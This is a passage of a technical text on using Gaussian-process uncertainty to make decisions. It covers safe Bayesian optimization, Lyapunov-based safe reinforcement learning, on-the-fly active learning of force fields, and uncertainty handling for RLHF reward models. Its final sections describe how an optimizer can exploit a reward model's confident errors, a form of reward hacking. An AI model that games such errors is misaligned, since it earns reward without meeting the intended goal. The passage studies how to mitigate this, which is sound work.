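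Any error in the size of σ∗ carries over into the rule. If σ∗ is too small by a factor of 3.2, as it was for the magnet below its phase transition, the probability of a large error at the threshold is 42 percent instead of 1 percent, and the expected loss from acting is 42 times the loss from abstaining.

Saturation can prevent the rule from ever triggering. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and t = 3, the reported probability of a large error is only 0.27 percent even infinitely far from the data, so the system never abstains. Yet in the straight-line example, the error at x = 10 is 10. The threshold has to be below the prior standard deviation for the rule to trigger.

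If the standard deviations rank errors well but are too large or too small, the user can set the threshold from past errors. The user sorts held-out predictions into groups by standard deviation, finds the share of large errors in each group, and has the system abstain in groups where that share exceeds A/C. The held-out predictions must include inputs as unfamiliar as those the system will meet.

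### Staying where the model is sure

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system while trying to keep performance above a safety threshold in every trial. Sui and colleagues tested it on movie recommendation and on spinal cord stimulation, a medical treatment. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

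1. Fit a GP to the results so far. At each setting, compute a lower and an upper bound on performance, which are the prediction minus and plus β standard deviations.
2. Extend the safe set. The original version uses a known limit L on how steeply performance can change. If the lower bound at a safe setting x is l(x), performance at x′ is at least l(x) − L|x − x′|, so x′ is also safe if this number is above the threshold.
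3. Find the safe settings worth trying. Some could be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. Others could enlarge the safe set if the result is good.
4. Try whichever of these settings has the widest interval.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the slope limit and treated a setting as safe if its lower bound was above the threshold. With β set to 2, they tuned the controller of a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, with no failures during the experiments.

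An example shows how the safe set grows under this simpler rule. Suppose the setting x cannot be negative, true performance is 2 − x²/2, and the safety threshold is 0, so settings up to x = 2 are safe. The GP has the same prior and noise variance as in the one-observation example, β is 2, and each measurement happens to be exact. Each new trial is near the edge of the current safe set.

| Trial | Setting | Measured performance | Safe set afterwards |
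|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.68 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.02 | 0 to 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.38 | 0 to 1.9 |

The steps become shorter as performance falls, and the safe set approaches the true limit without crossing it. This depends on the length-scale. If the user had set it to 3 instead of 1, the safe set would have reached 2.5 after the first trial, and the second trial could have been unsafe.

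Safety also depends on where the interval levels off. Far from the data, the lower bound is −2, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm avoids distant settings. With a safety threshold of −3, the algorithm would classify every setting as safe before the first trial, although true performance falls below −3 soon after x = 3.

### Staying where the system can recover

For a robot or a car, safety usually depends on where the system goes next. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If the controller lowers this quantity at every step from every state where it is at most c, a system that starts in one of those states stays among them and eventually reaches the target. Those states are called a region of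 attraction.

The GP models the difference between the real system and a simple physical model. Because the next state is uncertain, the method checks whether the Lyapunov function decreases even in the worst case that the GP's interval allows. It runs this check on a fine grid of states, with a margin for the states between grid points, and finds the largest c for which every state with a Lyapunov value of at most c passes. Those states form the safe region. To learn more, the method tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those that keep the next state inside the region, then updates the GP and the controller.

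In a simplified case with one state variable x, let the Lyapunov function be the distance |x| from the target, and let the predicted next state be 0.6x. With a factor of 2, a state passes if

0.6|x| + 2σ(x) < |x|

which means that σ(x) must be below 0.2|x|. At x = 1, the standard deviation has to be below 0.2, so the controller needs measurements nearby. Close to the target, almost no uncertainty is acceptable, which is one reason the method needs an initial controller known to work there.

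The opposite happens far away, where the standard deviation levels off at its prior value while the permitted uncertainty keeps growing. If the prior standard deviation is 1, every state beyond |x| = 5 passes without any data. Once measurements have certified the states up to 5, the region of attraction has no outer limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues combined a Matérn kernel with a linear one, so their prior variance grows with distance without levelling off.

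Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The physical model assumed too small a mass and no friction, and the motor was too weak to recover from large angles. After 50 measurements, the estimated region of attraction had grown but was still inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. The safety proof uses a factor derived from a norm bound, as described in the section on guaranteed error bounds. In the experiments, they fixed this factor at 2 because the proven value was too cautious.

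### What happens with a convenient factor

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues found that published work had replaced the proven factor with 2, 3 or 4. They knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the proven factor.

The first test covered the band alone, using 100 random functions of inputs from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets per function with all measurements taken at inputs between 0 and 1. With the correct kernel and a factor of 2, the function left the band somewhere in 27 percent of data sets on average. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so some functions almost never left the band and others almost always did. Saturation probably explains much of this variation. Because the length-scale was only 0.14, the band's limits were −2 and 2 over most of the input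 range, and whether a function crossed them there depended on the function, not the data set.

They then ran SafeOpt with 20 trials per run and 10,000 runs for each of 100 functions. Final performance in the table is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the algorithm achieved.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
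|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| Proven factor, norm bound 2.5 | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Proven factor, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| Proven factor, norm bound 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |
| Slope limit instead of GP interval | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

With the factor of 2, only 4 percent of runs were unsafe on average, so a few quadrotor flights would probably succeed even if the factor isn't safe. For the worst function, more than a quarter of runs were unsafe, and an engineer can't tell beforehand whether their system resembles that function. With the correct norm, the proven factor was safe in every run, but in almost a third of runs the band was too wide for the algorithm to start exploring. A length-scale four times too long caused violations even with the proven factor.

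The last row is their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It doesn't use the GP to decide what is safe. If the slope is at most L and the noise never exceeds E, a measurement y at x guarantees that

performance at x′ ≥ y − E − L|x − x′|

and x′ is safe if the right-hand side is at least the threshold. The GP only selects which safe setting to try next, so a bad variance can waste trials but can't cause an accident. In the earlier example, the slope between 0 and 2 is at most 2. With exact measurements, the safe set grows to 1.0 after the first trial, 1.75 after the second and 1.98 after the third, faster than with the GP's interval.

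This moves the assumption from the norm to the slope. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a limit on how fast a quantity changes, but that nobody knows how to derive a norm bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that safety cannot currently be ensured in practice for algorithms that rely on a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replies that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as a norm, and instead estimates the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) also does. Measurements alone cannot rule out a larger norm, so these methods need a further assumption too. In the experiments, LoSBO's slope limit was calculated from the true function, which an engineer would not have. But engineers know slope limits for some physical systems,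 and for those LoSBO seems the safer choice.

### Asking for new data

A mistake does less harm in a simulation of atoms than on a quadrotor, because nothing breaks. *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) introduced FLARE, in which a GP predicts the forces on the atoms and the simulation moves them in small steps. At each step, the program compares the standard deviation of every predicted force with the fitted noise level. If any standard deviation exceeds that level, or twice that level in some runs, the simulation pauses for an accurate quantum-mechanical calculation. The program then adds the most uncertain atoms to the training data, refits the hyperparameters and continues.

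Comparing the standard deviation with the fitted noise level helps avoid calculations that wouldn't improve the model, because the noise includes errors that more data can't fix, such as those from ignoring distant atoms.

One run heated solid aluminium until it melted. The program requested fewer than 50 calculations in the first half of the run, then many in quick succession just after melting. The total stayed below 100. The fitted noise rose sharply in the liquid, and the threshold rose with it, so the program accepted larger errors there than in the solid. Silver iodide starts to conduct silver ions rapidly at 420 kelvin, and 39 calculations were enough to train a model that placed this change between 400 and 450 kelvin.

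Vandermause and colleagues also tested the variance far from the data. They trained a GP on an aluminium structure with the atoms displaced by up to 5 percent of the lattice spacing, then tested it on displacements of up to 50 percent. The average standard deviation rose above the noise level once the displacement exceeded 5 percent, so the trigger would have worked. Beyond 20 percent, the standard deviation was close to its ceiling and the model substantially underestimated the errors. The ceiling does little harm for this use, because the program only checks whether the threshold has been passed. Refitting the hyperparameters after each calculation also lets the ceiling rise when larger forces occur in the simulation.

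Later programs differ in how they measure uncertainty and set the threshold. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, review more than seventy studies and find that such methods often reduce the number of reference calculations tenfold. They describe a test of a related method for linear models, which uses an extrapolation grade instead of a variance. The grade exceeds 1 when a configuration is outside the range of the training data. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of calculations from 3,712 to 397 and hardly changed the typical force error, but it increased the largest error.

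There is no standard uncertainty threshold for requesting a calculation. According to *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), one line of work usually requests one when the force uncertainty exceeds 0.2 to 0.4 electronvolts per ångström, while a study of silicon and oxygen used thresholds of 1 to 2. *aims-PAX* (2025), which uses an ensemble, compares each uncertainty with a moving average of recent ones rather than with a fixed threshold. Because this average falls as the model improves, some configurations always exceed it, so the user has to decide when to stop.

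A trigger can only respond to configurations that the simulation reaches. Chepkasov and colleagues describe tests of neural-network potentials on 112 materials. Errors on test data were tiny, but the potentials got rare events wrong for about 9 percent of the materials. In copper iodide, the model had not learned a defect that forms spontaneously. Some programs therefore push the simulation towards uncertain configurations. With this method, one molecule transferred a proton 90 times in half a nanosecond, compared with none in an ordinary simulation at the same temperature.

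Chepkasov and colleagues also warn that uncertainty estimates are often least reliable where they matter most. In at least one study, random selection produced a better model than active selection, which can favour distorted structures that are irrelevant to the task. A moderately good ranking is still useful when a false alarm takes up only a minute of computing.

### Handing over to a better judge

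Developers of language models face a similar choice between a quick prediction and a slow check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A strong language model that reasons before it answers can judge responses more accurately than a typical reward model, but it is much slower.

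In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a GP layer to decide when to call the judge. They built a preference model, which compares two responses to the same prompt, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an SNGP layer, the approximate GP on learned features described in the previous section. They trained it on 6,766 human comparisons. When the model's uncertainty about a comparison exceeds a threshold, they send the comparison to the judge, an open-weight reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1.

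They use only the part of the uncertainty that comes from missing data, not the part that comes from two responses being about equally good, because a judge has little to add in that case. They compare pairs because the uncertainty about a single response's score would be ill-defined. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every human comparison unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine any one score.

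The SNGP layer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The next table gives results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. The random method sends the judge the same number of comparisons as the method it is compared with. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random ones sent | Points gained per 100 extra calls, most uncertain sent |
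|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 1.2 |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 0.56 |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 0.31 |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 0.04 |

A user can set the threshold from the last column by lowering it until the next hundred calls cost more than the added accuracy is worth. On RM-Bench, a harder set with 11,943 comparisons, sending 44 percent of comparisons to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9 percent. Choosing the same share at random gave 77.1 percent, and the judge alone scored 88.1 percent. The gain per call there stayed almost constant up to 44 percent, so the variance separated a large group of doubtful comparisons from the rest but ranked comparisons poorly within that group.

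Counting calls slightly overstates the method's savings, because the judge takes longer on uncertain comparisons. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24 percent of comparisons took 540 seconds, about the same as sending a random 42.5 percent, but was 1.5 points more accurate. Sending everything took 1,113 seconds. On RewardBench's safety questions, however, random selection did better, scoring 91.6 percent against 90.0 percent for uncertainty-based selection when 42.5 percent were sent. The preference model probably had low uncertainty on some of its safety mistakes.

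Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a language model. With 18 percent of comparisons sent to the judge, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended questions, was 29.8 percent, compared with 28.5 percent when the comparisons were selected at random and 28.1 percent without the judge. These differences are small, and at the lowest rate of calls random selection scored only 26.5 percent, lower than without the judge. Sending random comparisons to a better judge should not make the model worse, so chance variation between training runs may be as large as the gains. The evidence that the variance finds doubtful comparisons is much stronger than the evidence that sending them to the judge produces a better language model.

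### Discounting uncertain rewards

When no better judge is available, the training program can subtract something from uncertain rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the rules in use are cases of one formula. They treat the reward r of a response as a distribution and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a worse one, but pays a penalty for departing from the original. A coefficient β, unrelated to the factor in SafeOpt, sets the size of the penalty. The worst the adversary can do gives

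discounted reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the original distribution. If β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the result is the mean reward. As β approaches zero, the result is the lowest possible reward. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose one response has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With β = 1, the discounted rewards are 1.9 and 1.0, so the response with the smaller standard deviation ranks higher. With β = 10, they are 2.0 and 2.8, and the order reverses.

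Most developers estimate the variance from an ensemble of reward models, whose predictions may not follow a Gaussian distribution. If eight models out of ten give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2, the mean is 1.2. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −1.6, but the Gaussian version gives −4.5, far below any model's prediction. At β = 5, both give about 0.9. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical error of 71 percent with five models, and they note that models in an ensemble can share the same faults and so agree on a wrong reward.

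A GP layer avoids the need for several models, but the discount is proportional to the layer's variance, so a variance that is ten times too small makes the discount ten times too small. Hahami and colleagues suggest that developers who tune the discount by trial and error may be correcting for such mistakes without knowing it.

With a constant prior variance s² and prior mean m, a GP's discounted reward far from the data is m − s²/(2β) for every response. If m is not too high, a language model gains nothing by producing completely unfamiliar responses. This protection also requires the network's features to separate unfamiliar responses from familiar ones. The risk is greater at moderate distances, where the predicted reward may still be rising and the variance has not yet reached its maximum.

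Discounting can go too far and exclude good responses. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) control the discounting by training the reward model to give low scores to the responses it would currently select, while still fitting the human comparisons. On a summarization task, the share of summaries preferred to human-written ones rose from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. Their method doesn't use a variance, so the result supports cautious rewards in general but provides little evidence about GPs.

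### Why optimization is a hard test

An optimizer that maximizes a predicted reward favours responses whose reward the model overestimates. Similarly, relaxing a structure to its lowest predicted energy favours configurations whose energy the model underestimates. One of the neural-network potentials in the review by Chepkasov and colleagues had a stable state that does not exist in the real material, and a simulation can settle in such a state.

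If the GP's assumptions were correct, this selection would not reduce coverage. The 95 percent probability derived earlier holds for every set of measurements, so it still holds when a program uses those measurements to choose the input. That guarantee is lost when the prior is wrong. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true value of 0, and their predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, which matches the model's stated uncertainty. The 95 percent intervals contain the true value for about 950 candidates. But the candidate with the highest prediction typically has an error of about 3.2, and its interval practically never contains the true value. Subtracting a discount for uncertainty doesn't help, because every candidate has the same variance and the ranking stays the same.

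A discount can also steer the search towards confident errors. Suppose the reported standard deviation is 0.1 for ten of the 1,000 candidates, although their errors are as large as the others'. If the program maximizes the prediction minus two standard deviations, it selects one of those ten more than half the time. Yet they would barely change the results of a test on random inputs. Deliberately constructed inputs can also produce wrong predictions with low variance.

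For this reason, a variance that ranks errors well on ordinary test data may fail once an optimizer uses it. A system can reduce this risk by measuring the true outcome at the inputs the optimizer selects and updating the model with the results. SafeOpt does this after every trial. FLARE does it only when the variance passes the threshold, so it can still miss low-variance errors. Xu, Lu and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to train the language model but did not update the preference model with them, so the optimizer could exploit the preference model's low-variance errors throughout training.
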